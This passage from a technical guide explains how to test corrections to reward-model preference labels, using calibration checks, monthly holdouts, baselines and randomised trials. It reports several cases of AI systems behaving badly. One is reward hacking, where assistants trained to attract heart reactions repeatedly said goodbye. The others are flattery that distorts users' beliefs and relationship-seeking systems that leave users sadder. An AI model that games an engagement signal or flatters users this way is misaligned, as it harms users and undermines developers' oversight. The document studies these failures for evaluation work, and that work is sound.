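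A low calibration error can mislead in two ways. First, opposite errors may cancel within a bin. Correcting by grade alone predicts a 54% win rate for every "slightly better" pair, which is right on average but 8 points too high when the preferred response is longer and 12 points too low when it is shorter. The developer should therefore draw separate curves for longer and shorter preferred responses and for the main kinds of request. Second, if the order of responses is random, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The loss on held-out behaviour reveals this problem because it is higher when predictions fail to separate winners from losers.

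The curves are also noisy. With 200 pairs in a bin, even a perfect model's predictions would differ from the observed rate by about 3 points on average.

The project should stop here if the corrected probabilities do not have a lower loss on held-out behaviour than the uncorrected model's. It should also stop if a main group of pairs still shows a gap too large to be due to chance after the developer has refitted the correction once.

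### New prompts and later months

A random split tests the correction on the same month, the same AI systems and similar prompts, which can make the correction look far more durable than it is. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on successive batches of labels and tested each model on the next batch. The table shows accuracy for judging a reply in a saved conversation and for judging replies while chatting with the system.

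| Newest batch in training | Saved chats, same batch | Saved chats, next batch | Live chats, same batch | Live chats, next batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| October 2024 | 72.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0% |
| November 2024 | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

On live chats, the reward models' agreement with the labels fell close to chance within about a month. Both the users' conversations and the chatbots changed between batches, so we can't tell from the table which caused the drop. Although these figures don't measure behaviour, the same changes also affect a correction fitted to behaviour.

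The developer should fit the correction on earlier months and test it on the next month, including prompts on topics the calibration sample did not cover. Purchase rates for cars predicted computer purchases only roughly, and a correction fitted to recipes may be no more accurate for legal questions.

A correction should be tested separately on new AI systems. *CHARM* (2025) adjusts reward models using people's votes in Chatbot Arena. It plots the win rates between systems expected from the votes against those given by the reward model. The adjustment used only two systems, but it also improved the match for others. This is encouraging evidence that a correction can transfer, although the votes are themselves stated preferences.

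In Landesberg and Narayan's audit of new systems and periods, the developer keeps the calibration if the average prediction error is consistent with zero. Otherwise, the developer recalibrates or stops making claims about how good the system is in absolute terms. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest a stricter version that checks the error separately in ten bands of predicted score.

If the correction beats the original labels on a random split but not on data from the following month, the developer should stop using it unless they can afford to collect a new calibration sample every month.

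### Comparison with a simple baseline

A correction can pass the earlier tests mainly because it makes the labels less confident. The developer should compare it with the simplest way of doing that, which is to shrink all labels equally.

Suppose half of the pairs in the invented example are labelled "much better" and half "slightly better". The preferred response then wins 66% of the time overall, so equal shrinkage gives every label a probability of 66%. The table shows the expected loss on held-out behaviour, where lower is better.

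| Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.693 |
| 66% for every label | 0.640 |
| Based on grade | 0.607 |
| Based on grade and length | 0.592 |

About half of the total improvement comes from equal shrinkage, which needs only one number. Adding length to the correction reduces the loss by 0.015, and the developer would need about 1,000 held-out pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. But all the reversed labels come from adding length, and only reversed labels can change which response ranks first for a given pair.

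The developer should abandon the full correction if it does not clearly beat equal shrinkage, because tuning the penalty would achieve the same result with less work.

### A randomised trial

The final test is to train one system on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, then randomly assign users to the two systems. The developer should tune the penalty equally carefully for both, or an effect of the penalty could be mistaken for an effect of the correction.

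Reward model scores can predict user behaviour very well before anyone trains on them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's AI assistant would react to a message with a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant, none of which had been trained directly to attract hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real reaction rate.

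Han and colleagues then added this score to the training reward and ran a trial with at least a million prompts per group:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the system learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The trial confirmed that the reward model could raise its target, but the harm was visible in the helpfulness scores and the text of the responses. A trial of a label correction should likewise measure an outcome that the developer did not use to fit the correction.

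Heavy training can also make reward model scores stop predicting behaviour entirely. Seven of the eight chatbot versions that Nie and colleagues tested after launch increased engagement in week-long trials. The exception, version 12, had the best reward model result. Its responses beat those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but in the trial, users who engaged with it did so 2.9% less. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had favoured version 12 only 43.7% of the time.

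Meta now treats a large disagreement between its two reward models as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%. This is a useful check before a trial, but the threshold is based on a single failure. Later versions stayed below the threshold and did better, but their training data and annotation guidelines had also changed.

A week may be too short to tell whether a correction helped. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with an AI system that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking systems 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap was only 4 points by the twentieth session. If the gap shrank steadily, it would still have been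 over 9 points after the first week. Relationship-seeking systems also made people sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

Each user in a trial should stay with the same system for several weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 50% to 52%, the trial also needs about 9,800 users per group.

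The developer should set the stopping rules before seeing results. It should not release the corrected system if the independent outcome fails to improve, an early advantage fades, or a main group of users does clearly worse. Expert testers should also be able to stop a release. After its sycophantic update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

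### Signs of a failed correction

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The criterion rewards habit or flattery | The criterion improves, but task success and later ratings do not |
| The calibration sample is unlike the user base | Predictions fit linked users but miss in a random sample of all users |
| Behaviour changes once the system changes | Prediction errors grow with each new version |
| The correction silences people whose behaviour is rarely recorded | Many reversed labels in groups with few linked pairs |

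Later ratings do not catch every kind of flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI system risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When the harm seemed to have happened, ratings were well below average for distorted values and actions, but still above average for distorted beliefs. The developer therefore also needs to check independently whether answers to factual questions were true.

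Heart reactions are an unrepresentative sample. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, and these were concentrated in uses such as companionship and personal writing. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. To detect this kind of failure, the developer can later ask a small random sample of all users what happened, instead of relying on those who left feedback.

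The same user rating can mean something different when the assistant's behavior changes. Nie and colleagues found that when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, users often save the thumbs-up for the final answer. Training on such ratings discourages questions, and the assistants that Han and colleagues trained to attract hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. A correction fitted when the assistant asked many questions may therefore be inaccurate for a version that asks few.

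The last failure is the easiest to miss, because the overall result can still be positive. If success rises by 1 point for 95% of users and falls by 10 points for the other 5%, the average rises by 0.45 points. Shrinkage can cause this. If the developer gives the overall win rate the same weight as 20 pairs, a group with five linked pairs gets 80% of its estimate from the overall rate.

One check is to compare results across languages. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, and they collected extra preference labels to fix this. For each language and other main group, a developer should report the number of linked pairs and the share of labels the correction reversed. If a group has few linked pairs and reversals are common, it is safer to keep the original labels until there is more evidence.
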